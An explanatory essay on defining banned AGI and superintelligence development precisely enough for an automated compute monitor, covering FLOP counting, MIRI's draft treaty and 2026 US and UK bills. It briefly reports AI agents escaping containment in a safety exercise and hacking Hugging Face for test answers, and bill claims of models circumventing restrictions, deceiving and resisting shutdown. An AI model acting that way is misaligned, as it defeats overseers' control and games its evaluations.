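# Defining prohibited AGI development precisely enough for automated enforcement

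## What an automated ban on AGI has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially better than people at all or nearly all of them. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to forbid the development of one or both until somebody can show that it is safe. Under an automated ban, a computer system called the monitor would handle part of the enforcement. It would watch AI development and, when work fits the legal description of what is forbidden, raise an alarm or stop the work. So far the idea exists in essays, draft treaties and bills. Its supporters fear that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could permanently disempower or kill humanity, so they want the monitor to act before anyone finishes building such a system. This makes the legal description hard to write,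 because it has to identify dangerous work before any harm has happened, when most of the work looks like ordinary computing.

### How a model is made

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. The biggest systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. Engineers set the parameters by feeding the model data, usually text to begin with, and running a procedure on it. The procedure measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. This is repeated an enormous number of times. Any computation that adjusts parameters in this way is a training run.

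Pre-training, the first run, gives the model general language ability and factual information. Post-training then adapts the model, for instance by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Inference is the use of the finished model without changing its parameters, as when a chatbot answers a question.

A model's abilities come from training, so an inspector cannot determine them by reading its code. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit training by what the resulting system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. Their draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, therefore limits the computation used for training instead.

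The unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one step of arithmetic on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. Speed is usually compared with that of the H100, an AI chip from the American company NVIDIA that performs 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format. An "H100-equivalent" is any hardware with that capacity. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that these sixteen, running at half their top speed in a faster 8-bit format, would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have taken the same sixteen chips six years. Developers therefore run thousands of chips side by side in data centres, which are large enough for a monitor to watch.

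The words "AGI" and "superintelligence" are much less settled than the units. In their introduction, Scher and colleagues describe superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but their treaty text defines it as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No sensor could detect either property, and the two definitions might classify the same system differently. For example, a system that was excellent at virology and strategy but hopeless at everything else might meet the treaty's definition but not the introduction's.

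### Where the idea comes from

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny" in the essay *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) and the journal article *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012). The Nanny would be an AGI somewhat smarter than people, connected to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots, with orders to prevent threatening technologies and to give up control within 200 years. Goertzel addressed the objection that nobody could specify its goals precisely, calling this a tough problem without a perfect solution. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised a related objection, recorded in the Alignment Forum's entry *Nanny AI*, that making a Nanny safe would require solving most of the problems of making any superhuman AI safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that whoever first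 controls an AGI must use it for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from building a lethal one. His usual example is "burn all GPUs" (the chips that train AI), which he says he does not advocate and offers only to show how much power such an act would take. His *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* proposes that governments prevent lethal AGI by capping the computing power in any training run and lowering the cap as methods improve. Draft treaties have followed this approach, and they rely on meters, cameras, software and inspectors for monitoring rather than an AGI.

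### The parts of an enforceable definition

Every version of the ban, however ambitious, needs a text with the same six parts. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues contains all six, so it is a useful example.

An automated ban has to specify its object, which is the thing it exists to prevent. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the object is superintelligence, together with activities that "materially advance" toward it, because nobody knows how close developers can safely get. A monitor cannot detect the object itself, so the text also needs a trigger, an observable condition that makes the monitor act. The draft uses the size of a training run, with a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. No trigger can match the object exactly, so the draft says the parties must assume that any unauthorised development over the limits aims at superintelligence. This removes the need to prove intent, but it means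 a project is treated as a superintelligence project because of its size.

Exemptions allow certain classes of work that meet the trigger to go ahead. The draft lets a technical body grant them for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considers safe, even above the ceiling. Yudkowsky wanted no exemptions, even for governments or militaries.

The text must also specify how certain the monitor, or the people running it, should be before acting, and what action should follow. The draft calls for "credible information" before an inspection of a suspected site and "credible evidence" before the use of force. Officials can debate whether evidence is credible, but a program needs someone to choose a numerical threshold, such as a probability or a count of independent readings. That threshold depends on the response, because evidence strong enough to justify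 a telephone call may be far too weak to justify cutting power to the chips. Other possible responses include a log entry, a pause and, at the draft's most severe, sanctions and military strikes.

The sixth part is the reviser, the person or body with authority to change the other five. AI methods change quickly, so a limit that is sensible one year may be useless a few years later. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can change the FLOP limits immediately if delay would endanger security. The change lapses after thirty days unless an Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, agrees to keep it.

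### A training job at a data centre

Suppose a customer books 2,000 H100s at a data centre for ten days. Some facts about the job can be measured directly: which chips are running and for how long, how much electricity they draw and heat they give off, and how much data passes through the cables between them. The power draw alone is conspicuous. In a talk on the same treaty project, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Aaron Scher compares one H100's power consumption to an average home's.

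These readings don't directly show whether a job is training or inference, but they allow a fairly good guess. In a common arrangement for large training runs, groups of chips (64 per group in Scher's example) each process a different share of the data. After every step, the groups exchange the parameter changes they have calculated so that they all continue from the same model, which produces heavy traffic. Groups that only answer users' questions exchange little data. A monitor could therefore treat heavy, regular traffic as a sign of training, or the operator could restrict the cables to make large-scale training impractical. Both methods become less effective if engineers learn to train with less communication, and Scher describes the field of verification as early-stage.

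The amount of arithmetic is harder to estimate. At full speed for ten days, 2,000 H100s would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations in the 16-bit format. Chips never run at full speed, because they spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40 percent of full speed, the job comes to about 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is under the draft's ceiling. At 60 percent, it comes to slightly more than 10²⁴, which is over. The monitor can't tell from the booking alone whether the job exceeds the ceiling, so it has to estimate the percentage or take it from the customer.

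Other questions are even harder to answer by monitoring the wires. One is whether a job is a complete run, the last tenth of a longer one, or one of several pieces that the customer has spread across data centres. Another is whether it trains a weather model or a general-purpose assistant. The customer can declare the code and data, and inspectors can repeat a small piece of the computation elsewhere to see whether the results agree. Agreement shows that the declared computation took place, but the ban concerns what the finished model will be able to do, which this check does not show.

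The monitor can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive flags permitted work as prohibited, which happens if the monitor stops the weather model when that model was permitted. A false negative misses prohibited work, which happens if the monitor passes a prohibited run that the customer has cut into innocent-looking pieces. A more sensitive trigger generally misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms, and how bad that trade-off is depends on how rare violations are.

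Both terms are defined relative to the rule's text, which can itself be wrong. Suppose the weather model uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the drafters forgot to exempt weather models. A monitor that stops it has correctly measured the compute and applied the rule. Better sensors would not help, because the error is in the wording.

### When a machine applies the text

Badly worded laws can still work because people decide whether and how to apply them. A police officer can let a trivial offence go, a prosecutor can drop a case that the legislature plainly never had in mind, and a judge can read a clumsy clause narrowly and set a precedent for later judges. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and note that machines can now do all three for some offences. A red-light camera photographs the car, a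 program looks up the owner, and a printer produces the fine. They argue that legislators wrote many laws on the unspoken assumption that enforcement would be patchy and lenient, and that full automation makes this assumption false without changing the laws' wording.

Programmers also have to turn the ban's wording into code, which takes more judgment than it might seem. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a paper by Hartzog, Conti and two co-authors listed in Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), tested this with a very simple rule, the speed limit. The researchers recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers, working separately with the same data and speed limits, to write software that would issue speeding tickets. According to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, the programs issued anything from no tickets at all to one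 for every sensor reading above the limit. The law didn't specify whether ten minutes of continuous speeding was one offence or hundreds, because officers with radar guns had never needed to know. A ban on large training runs would similarly have to specify whether it counts as one run or two when a developer stops a run, changes a setting and starts again.

Programmers fill in whatever the drafters leave unspecified. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron found this in the automated systems that American agencies use for welfare benefits and other decisions. Programmers routinely changed the substance of rules while translating them into code, and the altered rules became policy for everyone the systems handled. Hearings did little to repair the damage, partly because hearing officers tended to presume that the computer was right. Citron also noticed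 that agencies tended to prefer policies that were easy to code over better ones, and a FLOP ceiling is appealing partly because it is easy to code.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how automation can apply a bad rule to far more people than a single official could. The government wanted to find welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*, the system divided a person's annual income by 26 to get a fortnightly figure, and automatically raised a debt where this differed from what the person had reported. If someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income, the system would calculate an average of $1,000 and treat that amount as unreported income in each fortnight of unemployment. The arithmetic is correct, but the method wrongly assumes that people earn the same amount every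 fortnight. The scheme sent debt notices to 526,000 people, and a Royal Commission later found it "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's statement on the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

Even a mistake this large may not be fixed quickly. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, reports that Robodebt drew heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019. *The Automated Administrative State* describes an American case in which a federal court stopped a state agency from using an automated system after officials admitted that they did not know how it worked. The officials had missed errors that the plaintiffs found, and often lacked the expertise to detect them.

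Citron reports the standard case for uniform enforcement by machine, which is that it treats like cases alike and is cheap. A ban on superintelligence has a stronger reason to want uniformity. Patchy enforcement of speed limits does little harm, but Scher and colleagues hold that a superintelligence must not appear anywhere even once, so they do not want the system to be lenient. However, an automated monitor also repeats its errors, both misses and false alarms, everywhere it runs. A developer who finds one way of arranging a training run that the monitor misses can use it in every data centre that runs the same software, whereas with a thousand human inspectors, the developer would have to fool each of them.

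As a compromise, Hartzog and colleagues suggest keeping people in one stage of enforcement whenever a machine takes over another. The treaty draft does something like this. Instruments may monitor the chips, but no training run above 10²² FLOP can start until American and Chinese inspectors on site approve it in writing, and either side can refuse. This is slow, and it will work only while there are few enough training runs for people to review.

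## Turning the feared outcome into a condition that can be checked beforehand

Supporters of a ban fear that a superintelligence will take control away from people or kill them. A law can forbid that outcome or something that comes earlier: an ability of the finished system, a kind of research, the use of too many chips, or the aim of building a superintelligence.

Suppose the customer who booked 2,000 H100s for ten days is trying to build a superintelligence. An official with the customer's internal plans could learn its purpose before anyone rented a chip. The booking shows the input, which is roughly how much computing the customer will have. Once work begins, an inspector can look at the activity, such as whether AI agents are designing the experiments. Nobody can test capabilities until there is a trained or partly trained model, and the outcome can be observed only after that.

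| What the ban forbids | Example | Earliest check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Trying to build a superintelligence | When a plan exists, from documents and witnesses | Developers who get there by accident or hide their aim |
| Input | A training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Before the run, from the chips booked | Dangerous systems that need less computing |
| Activity | Letting AI run AI research | While the work is going on | Methods that nobody thought to list |
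| Capability | Breaking into computer networks unaided | When there is a model to test | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out |
| Outcome | Human extinction or loss of control | After it happens | Nothing, but nobody can act on it |

Checks closer to the outcome bear more directly on the harm but come later. A huge training run may produce only a weather model, whereas a system that can break into military networks is worrying whatever its size. By the time a test finds that ability, the forbidden system already exists and somebody may have copied it. Purpose is the exception because it comes earliest and still bears closely on the danger, but no instrument can measure it.

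### Whether a vague definition would do

In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (2025), the lawyer Katalina Hernández objects to proposals that define AGI as roughly whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. Hernández argues that a law has to apply before the harm occurs, and that "extinction leaves no survivors to enforce it". The law should instead, in Hernández's view, forbid the conditions that make the catastrophe possible and punish anyone who creates them, regardless of intent. Hernández points out that European regulators can already fine a company for poor data security without waiting for a breach, and that American export law punishes the unlicensed supply of restricted software whatever the supplier intended.

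This argument rules out a law that applies only after extinction, but "could lead to" describes a risk, and courts often punish people for creating risks. Dangerous driving is a crime even when nobody gets hurt, and judges can apply that rule because people have seen which kinds of driving cause crashes. Nobody has ever seen a superintelligence take over, so two competent experts could disagree about whether the same model could lead to extinction and have no test to settle the matter. The main problem with the wording is therefore that nobody can prove the risk beforehand. Replacing "causes extinction" with "is capable of causing extinction" would let the law apply before the harm occurs, but the monitor would still have nothing to measure.

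Hernández was partly answering Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had asked on the forum LessWrong, where he posts as TsviBT, whether fuzzy definitions of AGI are a problem when the legal system uses fuzzy definitions constantly. Courts convict people of murder even though the crime depends on intent, which nobody can observe directly. TsviBT was also willing to accept imperfect enforcement, since even a ban that people could evade might slow the research. Researchers generally want to publish their work and to feel that society approves of it.

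Hernández replies that society can survive a wrong verdict in a murder trial but may not survive a mistake about AGI. The threat of prison also gives people a strong reason to avoid acts that might be illegal, whereas Hernández expects an AGI ban to follow the European Union's AI Act. That law relies mainly on fines and lets companies build prohibited systems as long as they don't sell or use them. Companies would then treat the ban as multinationals treat tax law, staying technically legal while avoiding perhaps 80 percent of its purpose.

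The prediction about fines does not fit the bills that followed in 2026. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison under the American bill and up to life under the British one. With penalties like these, vagueness might even help, because a researcher who doesn't know exactly where the crime begins will probably stop well short of it, though so will many people whose work is harmless. TsviBT's case is fair for a law that people read, worry about and argue over in court, but it fails for an automated monitor, which has to classify every job as permitted or suspect from what its instruments record. A ban could include both a broad prohibition for prosecutors and judges and a narrower, measurable trigger for the monitor.

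### What the nuclear numbers do

For the measurable part, Hernández looks to nuclear arms control, arguing that it succeeded by banning precursors with exact limits: nuclear tests of any yield, 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kg over 300 km. The numbers are real, but they aren't the thresholds at which a ban begins.

The International Atomic Energy Agency calls 8 kg of plutonium a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium the figure is 25 kg, counting only the isotope uranium-235. The agency uses these quantities to plan its inspections, including how small a loss inspectors should be able to detect. A country can lawfully hold far more under inspection. The missile figures come from the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement in which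 supplier countries agree to refuse most exports of missiles above that size. The regime does not forbid countries from building their own. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is a true prohibition, but it bans every nuclear explosion without setting a numerical threshold, and it has never entered into force.

The comparison is still useful because it separates the threshold for what is forbidden from the size of the smallest violation the monitor must be able to catch, two numbers that are easy to confuse. An AI ban needs both, because a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP does little good if inspectors can only find hidden runs a hundred times larger.

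The analogy also favours a different proxy from the one Hernández wants. Hernández suggests that a ban could name abilities such as autonomous replication, large-scale acquisition of resources and systematic deception, and stresses that these are only illustrations. None of them can be measured in units like kilograms. Computing power is the closest AI equivalent to plutonium because it is a physical input that inspectors can count. Hernández expects policymakers to choose it as a proxy and companies to get around it. Plutonium is a better proxy than computing power because a bomb maker can't do without several kilograms of bomb material, while AI developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing.

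### Superintelligence in three texts

The treaty draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets the highest threshold, the ability to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Read literally, this excludes a system that could overthrow every government but not kill everyone. Nobody could safely test whether a system can destroy humanity, and the draft relies on its compute ceiling instead.

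Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 in the Senate, in September 2026. Their advance summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives a two-part definition, and AI that meets either part is covered. The first part is AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that somebody can "easily" modify to reach that level. The second is AI capable of taking power away from humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government." Undermining a government is a much lower threshold than MIRI's, since a good propaganda system might do it without coming anywhere near destroying humanity.

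The word "match" matters most because matching people is the usual mark of AGI, so the ban as summarized covers AGI but calls it superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the bill unveiled on 23 September as banning AI that "exceeds" human cognition, which would allow a system that only matches it. A monitor's designers would need to know which verb applies, whether "human" means an ordinary adult or the best specialist in each field, and how many domains make a broad range.

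These questions are already practical. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the day Sanders announced the ban. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, it arguably met the summary's definition on the day it came out. Brockman had a product to promote, but a critic would have had no agreed test to use in disputing his claim.

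The word "easily" closes a loophole in which a developer releases a model with one ability switched off and lets customers switch it back on. But it needs a measure, because even a month's work by twenty engineers may be easy for a company that employs thousands. The drafters could set a budget, such as a maximum amount of money and computing that testers may spend on trying to modify the system.

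The British bill defines superintelligence without comparing AI with people. The published draft, the campaign group ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines it as an AI system that can seriously damage British national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. ControlAI drafted the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes an almost identical definition from the bill as introduced, and adds that bills of this kind rarely become law. The government doesn't support this one, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10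 says no*.

This definition does not require a theory of intelligence. It would exclude a brilliant mathematical system that had no means of resisting the state, but might include an adaptive computer virus that damaged national security and evaded the police, although nobody would call the virus superintelligent. The word "can" is also incomplete unless the definition specifies the circumstances, because the same model may be harmless on an isolated computer and dangerous once it has money and an internet connection. An amendment that Sobel had promoted earlier, described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, joined its criteria with "and", so it covered only systems that could do all three of the following: compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. The bill joins its verbs with "or", so any one of them is enough.

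### Precursors

No instrument can detect superintelligence as any of these texts define it, so both bills also specify precursors to it. In the American bill, these are traits of AI systems. Del Schlangen reported in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026 that the bill names six "precursor" traits, and that its general test is whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of these traits.

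The first trait on the list is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Schlangen names hacking into computers as another, and Roll Call adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The sixth may be resisting shutdown. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, includes it among the dangerous abilities the bill would ban.

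These traits are more specific than superintelligence, and testers can already look for some of them. As reported, however, they have no thresholds, so a program that bluffs at poker could count as deceiving humans, and a chemistry tutor could count for giving a weapons designer a little help. The phrase "could lead to" makes the boundary looser still, because skill at programming or mathematics could also lead to superintelligence. If the six traits are only examples, a court might add these skills to them. If the list is complete, the phrase adds little and the drafters could delete it. A monitor needs a complete list because it can't test for a trait that nobody has named.

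ControlAI's draft has three groups of precursors, corresponding to input, capability and activity. The input is computing power. The draft does not cap it but requires major suppliers to keep a register of who receives how much and, as far as they know, for what purpose. The capabilities are cyberattack, human manipulation, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology. They count only if the system can exercise them "independently", with people playing only a nominal part or carrying out its directions, so a tool that helps a human hacker does not qualify.

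The draft makes automated AI research a crime in itself when the AI shapes the aims or methods and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. A program can check this fairly easily by looking for the approval in a log, but it can't tell whether the person who approved the work had read it. In the published draft, the subsection that explains when an AI acts with enough autonomy also mistakenly refers to itself, when it evidently means the previous subsection. A judge would see what the drafters meant, but a program that followed the reference literally would get stuck in a loop.

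The two bills differ most in how they treat capabilities. The American bill bans any system that has a prohibited capability, while the British draft mainly regulates improvements. Under the draft, developers must take precautions against any "material improvement" in a listed skill, and work designed to produce one counts as helping to develop a superintelligence. An improvement is material if a person with relevant expertise would consider it meaningful. Ministers may set test scores as evidence of this, but the scores can't be conclusive. A monitor could therefore raise an alarm when a model passed a set score, but a person would still have to decide whether the developer had broken the law.

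### Systems that already exist

A ban on a level of ability applies to any system that has already reached it. Schlangen's main objection in Reason is that the American bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies have today. The bill's own sponsors said in their September press release that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", which are two of the listed traits. Schlangen also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research. Whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the bill says "automate *or* greatly accelerate", and "greatly" does not apply to "automate".

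Schlangen seems to be right about the wording. The sponsors would probably answer that this is the purpose of a pause. Sanders called it irresponsible to let companies that admit they don't fully understand their technology "make these products even more advanced", and the bill would halt advanced development until a new federal agency has rules in place. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so the sponsors seem to expect that some existing models will need changing. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call.

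That answers only half of the objection, because a pause explains a temporary ban on building stronger models, but not why possessing an existing one should be a crime. The precursor clause, as Schlangen describes it, covers development, possession and a company's internal use. Anyone who had downloaded a freely available model with a listed trait would apparently be breaking the law. If the sponsors want only a pause, existing systems need a separate clause. If they want existing models altered or switched off, they should say so in the text and set a deadline. Otherwise, a monitor that applied the text literally would raise alarms at every large AI company on its first day.

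Exempting all existing systems would be simpler, but hard to reconcile with the reasons for the ban. Axios describes an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. Those agents ran on existing systems, and an exemption by date might leave such systems in service.

Whether a rule covers existing models depends on the kind of target. A ceiling on training runs applies only to new runs. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the computation that MIRI's draft would allow, so under the ceiling alone nobody could train it again, but its owners could keep using it. Under the British approach, an existing model with a listed skill is not illegal in itself, but if ministers reasonably believe that the skill poses a material risk to national security, they can order the developer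 to stop using the model for up to six months at a time, even if nobody has broken the law. The British draft is less clear about new models. It measures improvement by the increase in "the AI system's capacity", which works for an update, but a model trained from scratch starts with no skills, so drafters would have to say whether to compare it with the developer's previous model or with the best one already in use. Under the first comparison, a company that was only catching up with its rivals could be committing an offence.

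A workable clause would give a cut-off date, list the exempt systems, and specify whether their owners may copy or retrain them as well as run them. The monitor can recognise a listed model by a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that holds its parameters. Changing even one parameter changes the code, so the monitor would detect retraining at once, but it would also flag a harmless repair. The drafter therefore has to decide how much an exempt model may change before it counts as new. Engineers can also give an unchanged model better tools, or run ten thousand copies of it together, and get abilities that nobody had seen when it was listed. The fingerprint would not detect this, so the exemption should end if later tests find a forbidden ability.

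## Choosing and counting a measure of computing power

When a ban limits an input, drafters usually choose computing power. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, gives two reasons. Developers can estimate before a run starts how much computation it will take, because they plan before booking millions of dollars' worth of chip time. Outsiders such as the data centre's owner can also check the estimate without seeing the developer's code or data.

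More computation also tends to produce a better model. Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 231 language models in which larger training runs generally produced models that were better at predicting the next piece of text, which is what pre-training teaches. The relationship is much weaker for any single skill, so an official who knows the size of a run can roughly guess the model's overall capability, but not whether it will be good at breaking into networks.

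### Amounts, speeds and other candidates

Of the available measures, total training FLOP is the most closely connected to what a model learns, but it depends on how the owner uses the hardware for months after installing it. FLOP per second describes the hardware itself, so an inspector can work out a cluster's top speed from an inventory on the day the owner installs it. A limit on speed can't forbid a particular training run, but it can make the run too slow to be worth attempting.

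Counting chips is simpler still, but one new chip may compute as much as several old ones, so the count must be converted to H100-equivalents. Memory matters because it has to hold the model's parameters during training. Bandwidth, the rate at which chips can exchange data, distinguishes a cluster that can train one large model from a warehouse of separate machines.

A power company can measure energy use from outside the building, but different chips do different amounts of arithmetic with the same electricity. Erben and colleagues suggest using energy to check developers' declarations and to help find undeclared clusters. They also consider a limit on spending. By an estimate they cite, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million, but the cost per FLOP falls by a factor of about 1.35 every year, and accountants could dispute whether to include salaries and failed experiments in the total.

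### Two ways to count

One way to estimate total FLOP is from the design of the model. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives a simple formula:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

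DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The formula counts only active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, so counting all 671 billion of its parameters would give about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 18 times too many. The formula also omits some arithmetic that grows with the length of the text, but this usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation.

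The other method starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the top speed of each chip and the utilisation, the average percentage of top speed that the chips reach. In the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI, the European Commission (2025) gives the example of a language model that took 370,000 hours of H100 time. At an assumed utilisation of 50 percent, this is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation between 20 and 60 percent, which would give between 2.6 × 10²³ and 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP for the same 370,000 hours.

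The two methods are most useful together. Suppose the customer who booked 2,000 H100s for ten days declares a model with 10 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴. At full speed, the chips could perform 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in ten days, so the declaration implies 53 percent utilisation, which is high but believable. If the customer had declared only 2 trillion tokens, the implied utilisation would be 7 percent, and an inspector should ask what the chips were doing the rest of the time.

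Honest estimates also differ. Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and they recommend averaging the results. The main text of their study uses the geometric mean, while the annex uses the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower. A rule enforced by a program must specify which average to use, because the choice can determine whether a run is legal. If the two estimates for a run are 8.5 × 10²³ and 1.19 × 10²⁴, the geometric mean is 1.006 × 10²⁴, which would make the run illegal under MIRI's ceiling, and the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10²³, which would make it legal.

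The Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent. This is reasonable when exceeding the threshold only adds paperwork. But a declared 8 × 10²³ FLOP could really be 1.04 × 10²⁴, so the drafters of a ban would have to specify whether the ceiling applies to the estimate or to the top of its margin of error.

### Which operations count

Chips can represent numbers with more or fewer bits, and halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format. Scher and colleagues count operations both as they are and as 16-bit ("half-precision") equivalents, then use the higher total. On the natural reading, a 32-bit operation counts as two, while an 8-bit operation still counts as one. A weather model that took 6 × 10²³ operations in 32-bit format would therefore count as 1.2 × 10²⁴ and need an exemption.

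According to Erben and colleagues, a 32-bit model performs only marginally better than a 16-bit model trained with the same number of operations, so the Commission's rule seems to reflect the danger more accurately. Neither rule reduces the count when developers use fewer bits. The doubling in MIRI's draft therefore mostly burdens people who need the extra precision.

Such a discount could be very large. Some experimental models use a single bit for most parameters and replace multiplications with additions, which use less energy. Erben and colleagues calculate from these models' energy use that the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16 for them. If a ban adopted that figure, the effective ceiling would rise almost fortyfold for anyone who could make the method work.

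Chips may also perform more operations than the formula counts. To save memory, engineers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. If the software repeats the whole prediction step, the chips perform eight operations per parameter and token instead of six, without improving the model. The Commission excludes this recomputation. A monitor that read counters on the chips would include it and get a total a third higher.

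#### Repeated runs and post-training

Every pass over the training data counts, including repeats. One of the Commission's example models went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the calculation uses 10 trillion tokens. Failed experiments don't count if they only taught the engineers something. This is fair to researchers, but a developer could call a run a failed experiment and then start the next run from its parameters. A ban could prevent this by adding the total from any earlier run to the count for a new run that uses its parameters.

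MIRI's draft has a similar gap. Its limits apply to each run, and its definition of a training run does not say whether successive runs count together. Read literally, it would let a developer train a model with just under 10²⁴ FLOP, then post-train it ten times with just under 10²³ each, for a total of almost 2 × 10²⁴, without breaking a limit. Inspectors would have to approve each run and could refuse, but a monitor that checked runs one at a time would find no violation. The EU's AI Act avoids the problem by using a cumulative total.

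#### Synthetic data

A model can also learn from material that an AI system generated, and generating that material may take far more computation than learning from it. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and only about 10¹¹ FLOP to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning would miss more than 99 percent of the computation.

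Erben and colleagues would count AlphaGo Zero's games because they were useful mainly for training that system. They would exclude synthetic text that any developer could reuse, partly because auditors can't easily tell which model wrote it. The Commission counts such data unless it is publicly accessible, and it includes rejected samples, so a developer who generates 100 answers and keeps the best ten has to count all 100. For a ban, the Commission's rule is safer, although developers willing to share their data with rivals could apparently avoid counting it by publishing it.

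#### Merged models and teachers

Developers can also combine the parameters of several models. Suppose a company trains ten models from scratch with 9 × 10²³ FLOP each, all legal under MIRI's draft, and merges them. The Commission would add up the computation, giving 9 × 10²⁴. Erben and colleagues would do the same for most mergers, counting any shared starting point once. But if the company built a mixture-of-experts model from the ten, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, giving 9 × 10²³, because a combined model doesn't gain ability in proportion to the computation behind it. They admit that developers could use this rule to hide computation. For a ban, the sum is safer because it prevents this, even though it exaggerates the danger.

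In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. When counting the computation used to train the small model, the Commission excludes what went into training the larger one. If a ban copied this exclusion, developers could distill any powerful model that predated the ban without its training computation counting toward the new model's total.

### MIRI's limits

Scher and colleagues set three limits on training, which they describe as best guesses. Above 10²² FLOP, a developer has to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP before inspectors decide whether to allow the training. Models trained with about that much compute have so far seemed harmless, and a hobbyist is unlikely to reach the limit by accident. The outright ban begins at 10²⁴ FLOP, which Scher and colleagues consider below the danger level for current methods, even if those methods improve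 somewhat.

The third limit, 10²³ FLOP, applies to post-training and is aimed mainly at models that predate the agreement. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these models, so governments can't realistically stop people from using them but can try to stop people from improving them much.

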